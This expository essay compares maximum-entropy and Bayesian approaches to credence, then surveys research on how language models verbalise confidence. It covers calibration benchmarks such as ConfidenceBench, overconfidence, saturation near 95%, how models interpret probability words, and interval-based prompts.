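In ordinary Bayesian updating, or conditionalisation, a forecaster's new credence in a claim after learning E is its old credence in the claim and E together, divided by its old credence in E. This agreed with the maximum-entropy norm in the stars example, but the two can conflict when the evidence is about an average.

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony identified the conflict in 1971. It arises even for a spinner with outcomes 1, 2 and 3. With no evidence, the norm gives each outcome a probability of 1/3. If we learn that the long-run average is 2.5, the norm gives 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. If we learn that it is 1.5, the norm gives the same numbers in reverse order. In both cases, the probability of a 2 falls from 0.333 to 0.268.

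The same happens for any average except 2. The exponential solution gives a 2 probability 1/(1 + e^λ + e^−λ), where λ is now the constant from the die calculation, and this is below 1/3 unless λ is zero. But a forecaster's credence should equal the average of the credences it might have after learning more, weighted by how likely it thinks each is. So a forecaster that follows the norm both before and after learning the average can consistently give a 2 a credence of 1/3 only if it is already certain that the average is 2. Otherwise it might pay 33 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if a 2 comes up, knowing that it will later value the ticket at 27 cents.

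Defenders reply that "the average is 2.5" constrains credences and isn't a possibility in the state space, so the forecaster had no earlier credence in it. In Williamson's theory, the evidence available at a given time determines the credences for that time, and no rule links them to earlier credences. Williamson (2009), in *Objective Bayesianism, Bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism*, argues that where maximising entropy and conditionalising give different results, the difference counts against conditionalisation. This reply avoids a formal contradiction, but it doesn't explain why a forecaster that can wonder about the average should ignore what it would believe after learning it.

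Williamson's 2010 book uses an example about a Scandinavian called Peterson, who is either Swedish or Norwegian. The forecaster starts with a credence of 0.2 that Peterson is Swedish, 0.2 that 80% of Scandinavians are Swedes, and 0.1 that both are true. It then learns that the 80% figure is correct. Conditionalisation gives 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for "Peterson is Swedish", while the maximum-entropy norm gives 0.8, which Williamson considers clearly better.

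The LessWrong post *In Defense of Objective Bayesianism* objects that the starting credences make sense only if the forecaster knew something else about Peterson. If he were a randomly chosen Scandinavian, the joint credence that he is Swedish and that 80% of Scandinavians are Swedes should have been 0.16, and conditionalisation would then also give 0.8. Williamson is right to discard the 0.1 if the forecaster made it up, but if it came from knowing that Peterson grew up in Bergen, moving to 0.8 throws away evidence.

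Van Fraassen's Judy Benjamin problem is another well-known case. Private Benjamin is lost in territory divided into four equal quarters. The Red and Blue armies each hold two quarters, a headquarters area and a second-company area. She starts with a credence of 1/4 in each quarter. An officer then tells her by radio that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in its headquarters area. The message seems to give no information about whether she is in Red territory, so many people think her credence in Red should stay at 1/2.

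The maximum-entropy norm lowers Judy Benjamin's probability of being in Red territory to 0.467. The entropy of her credences is the entropy of the Red–Blue split, plus the entropy within each territory weighted by that territory's probability. Before the message, both territories had an internal entropy of 0.69. The message's 3-to-1 odds between the two Red areas reduce Red's internal entropy to 0.56, so moving some probability to Blue raises the total. Any odds other than even would also lower the probability of Red, whichever Red area they favoured.

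Lukits (2014) argues that an intuitive approach to the case supports maximum entropy, and that opponents of the norm misapply assumptions about independence. The extreme case also gives the norm some support. If the officer had said that she was certainly not in Red's second-company area, three equally probable quarters would remain, and conditionalisation itself would lower the probability of Red to 1/3. A weaker message might reasonably lower it by less.

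How the officer arrived at the odds also matters. Suppose scouts have searched two-thirds of Red's second-company area without finding her. That area's share drops from 1/4 to 1/12, so the odds within Red become 3 to 1. Her credence in Red should then fall to 0.4. If the odds instead come from a general rule about where patrols end up once they have entered Red territory, her credence should remain 0.5. The constraint is the same in both cases, so a forecaster that keeps only the constraint can't distinguish them.

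### When the norm picks the edge of the range

If we know only that the chance of an event lies between 0.7 and 0.9, the norm gives 0.7, the permitted value nearest to 1/2. The obvious alternative is the midpoint, 0.8. The table gives the expected logarithmic loss from reporting each value.

| Report | True chance 0.7 | True chance 0.8 | True chance 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.526 | 0.441 |
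| 0.8 | 0.639 | 0.500 | 0.362 |

Reporting 0.7 has a lower worst-case loss than reporting 0.8 (0.611 against 0.639), as the worst-case theorem implies. But it has a higher expected loss if the true chance is 0.8 or 0.9, and its disadvantage at 0.9 is nearly three times its advantage at 0.7.

The maximum-entropy norm can also make forecasts badly calibrated. Suppose a model following it answers a thousand questions like this, with true chances spread evenly between 0.7 and 0.9. The model assigns a probability of 0.7 every time, but about 80% of the events will happen, so its calibration error is 0.1. The error is always towards 1/2.

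A cautious forecaster could minimise the largest amount by which its expected loss exceeds that of the best possible report, rather than the largest expected loss itself. This gives a more central answer, about 0.81. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss 0.116 above the best report's if the true chance is 0.9, while the excess from reporting 0.8 is never more than 0.037. A defender of the norm therefore has to explain why the forecaster should guard against a large loss that no report could have avoided.

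Paris replies that maximum-entropy probabilities are "quantified expressions of degrees of belief" and were never meant as estimates of objective probabilities. This is consistent, but users who ask a model for a probability often want such an estimate. Landes and Masterton prove that if the set of distributions permitted by the evidence is convex, includes its boundary and excludes the uniform distribution, the norm always selects a point on the boundary. They conclude that the norm fails as an account of how scientists estimate chances.

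George Masterton had earlier proposed spreading credence over hypotheses about the chance. If the chance is known only to lie between 0.7 and 0.9, the forecaster gives every value in that range the same density and reports the average, 0.8. Masterton and Jürgen Landes later showed that this method always selects the centre of mass of the permitted distributions, and that it also maximises entropy, but over chance hypotheses instead of outcomes.

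They also found a case that it handles badly. A coin comes from one of three machines. Machine A makes coins with a chance of heads between 0.48 and 0.52, B between 0.54 and 0.72, and C between 0.68 and 0.84. Williamson's method gives heads a probability of 0.5, and averaging over all the permitted chances gives about 0.67. Now suppose there are fifty machines of type C and still one each of A and B. The coin almost certainly came from a C machine, but neither answer changes because the permitted chances are the same.

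Landes and Masterton propose giving each of the 52 machines equal credence, then averaging within each machine's range, which gives (0.50 + 0.63 + 50 × 0.76)/52, or about 0.75. This brings back the partition problem, since someone could count machine A as two scenarios, one for chances below 0.5 and one for chances above. They reply that the evidence determines the scenarios. This reply is convincing for machines we can count, but they concede that they have no general method when the scenarios are unclear.

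Neither method is invariant in every respect. Masterton's gives the same answer if the forecaster also spreads credence over higher-order hypotheses about chances. Williamson's gives 0.7 if the language describes only outcomes, but 0.8 if it also includes chance hypotheses and the forecaster spreads credence over those. But Masterton's answer changes when we add irrelevant claims. If we add "the coin is heavy" to the language and average over all the permitted distributions, the probability of heads falls from 0.8 to about 0.79, while Williamson's stays at 0.7. Landes and Masterton call the result a draw, though they expect the centre of mass to be the better choice in most circumstances.

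### Ignorance and known even odds

The norm assigns a probability of 0.5 to "the number of stars is even", a claim we have almost no evidence about. It assigns the same probability to heads on a coin that a laboratory has tossed a million times and found to be fair.

One reply is that the difference between a coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias appears in other credences. Suppose we treat all possible chances of heads for the second coin as equally likely. Our credence in heads on the first toss is 1/2, as with the fair coin. But our credence in two heads in a row is 1/3, compared with 1/4 for the fair coin, because a first head is evidence of a bias towards heads. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, our credence in heads on the next toss would be about 0.7 for the second coin and still 0.5 for the fair one. This reply is available to the maximum-entropy norm only if its state space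 includes hypotheses about the coin's chance of heads. If the norm is applied just to sequences of tosses, it gives two heads a probability of 1/4 for both coins.

Defenders of imprecise probability distinguish known chances from ignorance by representing a person's credence in a claim as an interval or a set of probability distributions. The credence that a fair coin will land heads is exactly 0.5, while the credence that the number of stars is even might be the whole interval from 0 to 1. The philosopher James Joyce argues that a single number would be more precise than such evidence justifies.

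The approach is attractive when nobody knows how claims are connected. For the two drugs with chances of 0.7 and 0.2 of passing their trials, the norm gave a probability of 0.14 that both pass. An imprecise forecaster would give only the range 0 to 0.2, which is all that the evidence implies. For the probability that all ten drugs fail, the norm gave 0.001, while the range is 0 to 0.5.

Williamson objects that this is too weak, since often we can infer only that a probability lies between 0 and 1. It can also block learning as thoroughly as the maximum-entropy norm does. If a forecaster in the ball example starts with every distribution over the colourings, then after 99 reds its credence that the last ball is red is still the interval from 0 to 1, because some of those distributions strongly favour a final blue ball and the 99 reds don't eliminate them. The statistician Peter Walley avoided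 this by restricting the starting set, which is another assumption about how the balls are connected. One version of his model also starts with the interval from 0 to 1, but narrows it to 0.98 to 1 after 99 reds.

Roger White's objection concerns dilation, where learning something makes a precise credence imprecise. Suppose a friend has seen the book in the box. She covers both sides of a fair coin with stickers. If the book is red, she writes "red" on the heads side and "not red" on the tails side. If it isn't, she swaps the labels. She tosses the coin and it lands with "red" facing up. The coin has landed heads if and only if the book is red, so the two claims must now have the same credence. If our credence that the book is red was the interval from 0 to 1, our credence in heads expands from exactly 0.5 to that whole interval. The same would have happened if "not red" had come up, so we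 knew before the toss that looking at the coin would make our credence in heads imprecise.

Joyce accepts this result. He argues that once we see the label, judging whether the coin landed heads requires judging the colour of the book, about which we know nothing. He adds that the two possible labels leave us in different states, even though the interval for heads runs from 0 to 1 after either one. For example, a distribution that gives "red" 0.9 gives heads 0.9 after one label and 0.1 after the other. White thinks our credence in heads should stay at 0.5 because we know the coin is fair. Anyone who agrees has to let the label change the credence in "red" to 0.5, although a coin toss seems to be no evidence about a book.

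Imprecise credences can also leave a person undecided. Adam Elga considers two bets offered one after the other. To adapt his example, suppose the first bet loses $10 if a book is red and wins $15 if it isn't, while the second wins $15 if the book is red and loses $10 if it isn't. Accepting both guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with a single credence who maximises expected winnings will accept at least one. Someone whose credence that the book is red spans the interval from 0 to 1 may have no decisive reason to accept either, because each bet has a negative expected value at some probability in that interval. If they refuse both, they miss the guaranteed profit. They can avoid this by planning for both bets together, but then the interval alone doesn't determine what they should do when the second bet arrives.

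The lack of a suitable scoring rule is a more practical problem for evaluating language models. Suppose we extend the Brier score by assigning a penalty s to the report "0 to 1", whether the claim turns out true or false. A report of 0.5 always gets a penalty of 0.25. If s is 0.25 or more, a forecaster gains nothing by reporting the interval instead of 0.5. If s is below 0.25, a forecaster with a precise credence of 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads gets a better score by claiming ignorance. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved a general result of this kind in 2012. An ordinary numerical score therefore can't be used to train a model to give an interval exactly when its evidence is imprecise and a single number otherwise.

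A model can still write "0.5, but I have no evidence either way" for the stars and "0.5, because the coin is known to be fair" for the coin. A human reader learns the difference from the words, but a program that extracts only the number gets 0.5 in both cases.

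## How models state their confidence: experiments with numbers and words

A program that reads only the number in a model's answer depends on the model to write sensible numbers. Researchers have mostly tested whether models do this on questions with known answers, such as trivia and math problems, without deliberately withholding evidence. Models are usually overconfident on these questions, but the size of the error varies widely with the model and the prompt.

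### Early experiments and preference training

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) dates the first papers on stated confidence in language models to 2022. In one of them, Lin, Hilton and Evans asked a model for percentages and then fine-tuned it to improve their calibration. The same year, Kadavath and colleagues used the P(True) method. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes both papers as evidence that models can express calibrated confidence when prompted appropriately. But Xiong and colleagues (2023, 2024) found that stated confidence was often too high, though calibration tended to improve as models became more capable.

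By then, most models in use had gone through preference training. In the usual version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that earn a high reward. Models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this training, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 as evidence that it damages calibration even when accuracy improves.

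This damage doesn't necessarily extend to the numbers a model writes. According to Ulmer's team, Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that RLHF made token probabilities less calibrated but stated probabilities more calibrated. So asking an RLHF model for a number can work better than reading its token probabilities, though the number can still be too high.

Preference training seems to do more harm to the wording of answers. Ulmer's team describes a 2024 study in which Zhou and colleagues found that reward models scored plain statements higher than statements with a phrase like "I'm certain", and gave hedged statements negative rewards. Training on such rewards would discourage a model from expressing doubt, but would do little to encourage it to claim certainty. In 2025, Leng and colleagues found a bias towards high-certainty answers in both a reward model and a language model trained directly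 on preferences.

Other parts of training could have the same effect. Ulmer and colleagues counted percentages in several collections of text and found that 100% was especially common in newspaper articles, often in quotations from people expressing absolute certainty, while 50% was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. They couldn't establish whether commercial models had been trained on these texts. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to benchmark scoring, which gives zero marks for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, making guessing the better strategy.

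A model's stated confidence also depends on the social setting in the prompt. Ulmer's team put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one version the model played an employee trying to impress a boss, and in another a suspect under interrogation. Calibration varied widely between roles, with errors of up to 44 percentage points. Playing a suspect gives a model no new evidence about a trivia question, so at least some of its stated confidence reflected how a person in that role might talk.

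### Fifteen models on ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions, which they wrote themselves and kept private so that models couldn't have trained on them. A quarter of the questions concern physical situations, such as where a marble ends up after someone turns over a mug with a hole in the bottom. Another quarter are calculations that go wrong after a single slip, and another ask for a specific word in a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*. The rest are "unknowable", like the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

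After each question, the model had to give a letter from A to D and a whole number from 0 to 100 for the probability that its answer was correct. In the instructions, 100 meant complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. Each model answered every question three times. If a model refused to answer, the researchers scored the refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence.

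Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. The table shows those five, four of the better models and a human volunteer. Its last column gives the score each would have received by always stating its overall accuracy.

| Answerer | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score for a constant forecast |
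|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
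| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can score worse than a random guesser. If it is right 60% of the time and always states the same confidence, it scores 0.24. The guesser scores better because it is usually wrong, which makes its results easier to predict. The last column makes a fairer comparison, against a constant forecast. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did a little better than that forecast, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about the same, Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse.

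ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasize that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, an honour they give to Claude Opus 4.6. This is true only by a hair. The two have the same Brier score to three decimal places, and each model's score varied by more than the difference between them from one run to the next. What does distinguish the two is that Opus 4.6 got more questions wrong and still matched Gemini's score. Its confidence improved on a constant forecast by 0.079, compared with 0.040 for Gemini, so its numbers were more useful for telling which answers to trust.

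The volunteer's numbers were even more useful, with an improvement of 0.103. But this was only one person, with internet access and a minute for each question, so the result is weak evidence about people in general.

Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. Anthropic's Opus models improved from 0.191 to 0.149 to 0.103 over three versions. But newer models weren't always better, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored much worse than either of the older Gemini 2.5 models. More reasoning helped GPT-5 up to a point. Its score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort.

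### Later models and harder questions

Two studies include models released after those in ConfidenceBench. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% in its answers and was right about 82% of the time. Almost all its confidence ratings fell between 90% and 100%, so they would have given a user little help in finding the wrong answers. Anthropic's Fable 5 used more of the scale. It was close to calibrated in the standard condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

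Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra a much harder task. The model picked 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and stated a probability of success for each. Its stated probabilities averaged 0.617, but it succeeded on only 10.3% of the conjectures. Its Brier score was 0.351. Stating 0.617 for every conjecture would have given about 0.357, so varying its forecasts between conjectures barely improved its score.

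Part of this gap comes from the way the model chose the problems. Even if its estimates for all open conjectures were too high about as often as too low, the ones it rated above 50% would include a disproportionate number of overestimates, because overestimating a conjecture's probability can push it above 50%. Similarly, the winning bidder in an auction tends to be someone who overvalued the item. This selection effect could hardly explain a gap of 51 percentage points unless the original estimates were very noisy, but it means the figure doesn't apply to problems a user picks.

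On proof tasks, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives average calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 had a calibration error of 0.27 on one task despite being the second most accurate model.

These results are hard to compare with developers' own measurements. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports for nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine covered dozens of capability and safety tests, but none gave a calibration figure. The researchers offer this as an illustration and accept that they may have missed isolated cases. Outside researchers use different questions and prompts, so we can't tell which model is better calibrated from a calibration error of 0.07 in one study and 0.12 in another.

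### When nearly every answer gets 95%

Small models often give the same high number whatever the question. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) put 524 trivia questions to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and DeepSeek R1 families, and requested only an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of the answers had a confidence of 95 or more, although most of the models got only 59% to 76% of the questions right. Two of the seven models never gave a confidence below 50 in more than 500 answers.

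A developer could correct the average by replacing every 95 with 65, but the result would be the constant forecaster again. Cacioli measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A constant forecaster gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The seven models scored between 0.53 and 0.68, and these scores came from the small minority of answers below the top of the scale.

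Gemma 3 4B, a slightly newer model, had the same problem. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), the model's stated confidence was at the ceiling for 97.7% of its answers, and 57.2% were right. Its token probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers better than its stated confidence did (0.70 against 0.55), so the model had useful information that its stated confidence didn't reflect.

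Cacioli attributes the ceiling to the combination of model, prompt and task, not to a fixed property of small models. He notes that other researchers got more graded answers from the larger Gemma 3 27B. When he replaced the numbers with ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", accuracy fell below 5% in most of the models. In the new prompt, he asked the models to judge "the answer above" but didn't ask them to answer the question, which probably explains much of the drop. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about whether small models would do better with words.

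Models that reason at length before answering also tend to state high confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers clustered at the same high values as right ones.

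Wang and colleagues call this starting distribution a confidence prior, and show why rewarding calibration may not remove it. In reinforcement learning, a model tries answers and shifts towards those that earn more reward than average. The push towards a confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it, times how much its expected reward exceeds the average. Suppose a model gets a type of question right 30% of the time, and the reward is the negative of the Brier score. Stating 0.95 earns −0.63 on average and stating 0.3 earns −0.21, so 0.3 is much better. But if the model states 0.95 on 99% of its attempts and 0.3 on only 1%, the push towards 0.3 is about 0.004. If it stated each half the time, the push would be about 0.106, or 25 times as strong.

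This matches the result when they trained Qwen3-8B with such a reward. Calibration error fell, but the model got no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. It mostly moved probability among a few numbers it used often. On a harder set of mathematics questions, the trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues get better results by first fine-tuning the model on examples that cover the whole scale.

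### What models take probability words to mean

Many answers contain no number. If a model writes that side effects are "unlikely", the user has to guess what probability that means. Psychologists have studied this problem in people for over half a century, usually by asking them to put a number on each phrase. Mosteller and Youtz combined 20 such studies in 1990 and found broad agreement about most of 52 expressions. The notable exception was "possible", which some people put near 0 and others near 50%.

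Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign a number to each of 11 expressions of probability, ten times each. The models ranged from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and they put "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" very near 0, 50 and 100. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people.

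Models also give opposite words more symmetric probabilities. If "likely" means 80%, one might expect "unlikely" to mean 20%, for a sum of 100%. The table gives the actual sums.

| Pair of expressions | Sum for people | Average sum for models |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible + certain | 98 | 100 |
| Very unlikely + very likely | 93 | 96 |
| Unlikely + likely | 85 | 96 |
| Improbable + probable | 84 | 91 |

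The models' sums are closer to 100 because the models give both words in a pair higher numbers than people do. A patient who reads that a side effect is "unlikely" may therefore think it is less likely than the model would estimate if asked for a number. Petridis's team also reports a larger upward shift for negative words, but the difference averages only 2.1 percentage points (median 0.9), and the team calls it suggestive.

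To see whether each model uses its words consistently, Petridis and colleagues gave it a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase to describe that probability. In a separate conversation they asked the same model to turn the phrase back into a number. A model that is given 83, writes "very likely" and returns 90 has an error of 7.

Some error is unavoidable, because nobody has a different phrase for every percentage. With nine evenly spaced phrases, a perfectly consistent model would have an average error of about 2.8, while a model that ignored the phrase and always returned 50 would have an average error of 25. GPT-5.5 had the lowest error, at 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 had 6.6, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 had 15.0. Four models did worse than always returning 50: GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen-14B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. The researchers couldn't rule out that the numbers Mistral-7B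 returned were unrelated to the originals.

Models also differ in how consistently they choose words. Given the same number five times, GPT-5.4 nearly always wrote the same phrase, while Gemma4 8B used about three different ones. Asking for reasons made most answers steadier, but it sometimes led GPT-5.4 nano to reverse the scale, and in one trial the model put "impossible" at 90%.

How a model reads a phrase such as "unlikely" can depend on the claim it is attached to, which experiments that present the phrase alone cannot show. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave people and ten models sentences of the form "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how likely the speaker thought it was. The sentences made claims that nobody could check, such as ones about strangers' pets or flights. On these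 claims, seven of the ten models matched the typical human reading of 14 phrases more closely than individual people did. GPT-4's average readings were 4.6 percentage points from those of the 94 human participants, compared with 8.9 for an individual person.

The researchers then switched to general knowledge, where a model could tell whether the speaker was right. The six best models gave the same phrases numbers that were, on average, 7 percentage points lower when the statement was false. People showed a much smaller difference. For example, a model that thinks Lima is not the capital of Peru would give a lower number for Sonia's confidence that it is, though the question was about her opinion. Models can make the same mistake when they summarize. In an example from Belem and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two reports in which scientists called a conclusion "probable". One headline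 said that scientists "conclude" human activity drives climate change, while the other said that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between vaccines and autism. These headlines no longer report what the two groups of scientists said, though a reader may well prefer them.

### What the words predict

A model could understand probability words and still use them badly in its own answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* by having models answer questions with verbal expressions of uncertainty. They then assigned each phrase a number, choosing the numbers that best predicted which answers were right. For comparison, they compiled human interpretations of 115 phrases from earlier studies.

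For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, "very likely" had a fitted value of 0.355, compared with a human reading of 0.853. "Almost certain" had a fitted value of 0.677, compared with a human reading of 0.92. "I think" had a fitted value of 0.71, higher than both other phrases, which suggests that GPT-4o's answers were less likely to be correct when it said "very likely" than when it said "I think".

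The individual values are not very reliable. "Likely" got exactly 0, which can't be its general meaning, and "can", "reasonable to assume" and "very likely" all got 0.355. This suggests the data contained too few examples to separate the rarer phrases. The method also tends to give similar values to phrases that share letters, such as "likely" and "very likely", which helps when examples are scarce but understates real differences.

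The broader result is more convincing. Duan and colleagues used the human readings of the phrases to predict which of GPT-4o's answers to school mathematics problems were right. A wrong answer was more likely than a right one to have the higher confidence (the score was 0.41, where chance is 0.5). Using fitted values instead raised the score to about 0.6. In the experiment by Petridis's team, however, GPT-4o turned numbers into words and back with an average error of only 7 points. The problem was evidently how GPT-4o assigned phrases to its answers, rather than how it interpreted the phrases.

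### Questions a model can't answer

A model could have learned or could work out the answers to most of these questions. The exceptions are the 50 unknowable questions in ConfidenceBench, where models mostly stated 25%, which is also the maximum-entropy answer for four options. But the researchers supplied the options and explained that 25 means a random guess, so a model only had to recognize that it was guessing. If someone simply asks whether the kiosk in Madrid was green, the model has to decide what the alternatives are, as with the book in the box.

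The 25% was also too low. Strong models picked the right option far more often than one time in four, while the volunteer did so 28% of the time. The models may have known what colours such kiosks usually are, or picked up hints from how the options were written. The result shows that a model can have some basis for an answer even when the question states no useful evidence. If a model is right 40% of the time, stating 25% raises its expected Brier score by only (0.40 − 0.25)², or 0.0225.

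A model that recognizes unanswerable questions can still be overconfident on other questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions but severely overconfident about physical situations and words in books. The colour of a kiosk on a particular day is obviously hard to know, but the fifth word of a chapter in a famous novel seems like something a model might remember, and the model can easily produce a plausible word even if it doesn't.

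A good average on factual questions can hide such cases, and it covers only answers the model chose. Claude Opus 4.6 could keep its excellent record on multiple-choice questions and still give a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 when a user asks whether an obscure drug passed its trial.

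## What models report when evidence is scarce or ambiguous

Quiz questions can show whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but not how that confidence responds to evidence. To test that, researchers have to keep the task the same and change how much they tell the model. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) did this with a letter puzzle in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*. They also tested prompts that let a model report an interval instead of a single number.

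### Prices and intervals

Even odds can reflect either knowledge or ignorance, as with the fair coin and the number of stars. One of the team's examples is the question of which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup. England and Wales hosted it together, so a well-informed model might give each 0.5, but so might a model with no information about cricket.

In the team's betting prompt, the model sets a price for a ticket on each candidate answer. Each ticket pays $1 if its answer is correct and nothing otherwise. The prices must add up to exactly $1, and a program repeats the request until they do. The entropy of the prices measures the model's uncertainty about which answer is correct.

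The interval prompt requires a lower and an upper probability for each answer. The lower is "the smallest probability you consider plausible", and the upper is the largest the model considers defensible. The lower probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

Yang and colleagues summarize the intervals with a single score, maximum mean imprecision, which is the largest gap between upper and lower probability for any set of answers. For one answer, the gap is the width of its interval. With many answers there are too many sets to check, so they use an upper limit on the score, which is 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities. A model's betting prices could be 50 cents both for heads and tails on a fair coin and for an even and an odd number of stars, but the scores can differ. The score is 0 if the model gives heads and tails lower probabilities of 0.5 each, and 1 if it gives even and odd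 lower probabilities of 0.

A third prompt has the model rate how plausible each answer is, and how plausible it is that the right answer isn't listed. These ratings don't have to add up to 1, so the model can rate an unlisted answer as plausible without lowering its ratings of the others. This is useful when nobody knows all the possibilities, as with the colour of the book in the box.

### Learning a letter puzzle

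In the puzzle, a hidden rule shifts each letter of a word 13 places along the alphabet, then moves the last letter to the front, so APPLE becomes RNCCY. The researchers also made each output letter lower case with probability p. GPT-5-mini saw up to 80 solved examples and had to transform a new word. More examples reduce the model's ignorance of the rule, while a higher p adds noise that no number of examples can remove. The scoring ignored capitalisation.

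With 80 examples, the researchers raised p from 0 to 0.5. The entropy of the betting prices and ordinary uncertainty (1 minus the model's stated confidence in its answer) both rose roughly in proportion, while the imprecision score barely moved. The researchers then fixed p at 0.25 and increased the number of examples. GPT-5-mini made fewer errors and its imprecision score fell, but its ordinary uncertainty did not. The paper describes this uncertainty as "high and flat" in the introduction but as rising in a later caption.

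That isn't necessarily a mistake. When p is 0.25, a four-letter answer comes out entirely in capitals with probability 0.75⁴, or about 0.32, and any other capitalisation is less likely. A model that had inferred the rule perfectly and interpreted the request as being about the exact string should state about 32%. It would also need some examples to detect that the capitalisation was random. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a single number mixes ignorance with noise, but it doesn't show that GPT-5-mini's number was wrong.

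### Ambiguous questions

Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary questions, some of which have several right answers. The entropy of the betting prices distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones better than three alternatives, including asking the model directly how likely the question was to be ambiguous. Ordinary stated confidence hardly distinguished them. But the betting prompt includes an instruction to consider other interpretations of the question, and this instruction may account for some of the prices' advantage over ordinary stated confidence.

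For questions with a single right answer, the test checked whether a method assigns more uncertainty to wrong answers than to right ones. The table shows results averaged over three sets of questions, and a score of 0.5 again means chance performance.

| Method | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper probabilities | 0.801 | 0.743 |
| Range of stated probabilities over five runs | 0.816 | 0.681 |
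| Four guesses, using confidence in the top one | 0.802 | 0.713 |
| Ordinary stated confidence | 0.797 | 0.697 |
| Sampling frequency | 0.665 | 0.615 |

Asking for intervals improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores but barely changed GPT-5's. These scores depend only on how the answers are ranked, so a model whose intervals were all ten times too narrow would score the same. The width of the intervals is also hard to check, because no ordinary proper score rewards honest intervals.

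In a further test, models usually chose the answer with the highest lower bound in their own probability intervals. This rule matched their choices more often than picking the answer with the highest single probability. It's weak evidence that the intervals reflect something the models use, because a model could simply give the highest interval to the answer it would choose anyway.

### Claims a model knows little about

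Asking a model about a claim can itself raise the model's confidence in it, a tendency that Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) call suggestibility in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*. In their example, a model that doesn't know who Kang Ji-hwan is might assign 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

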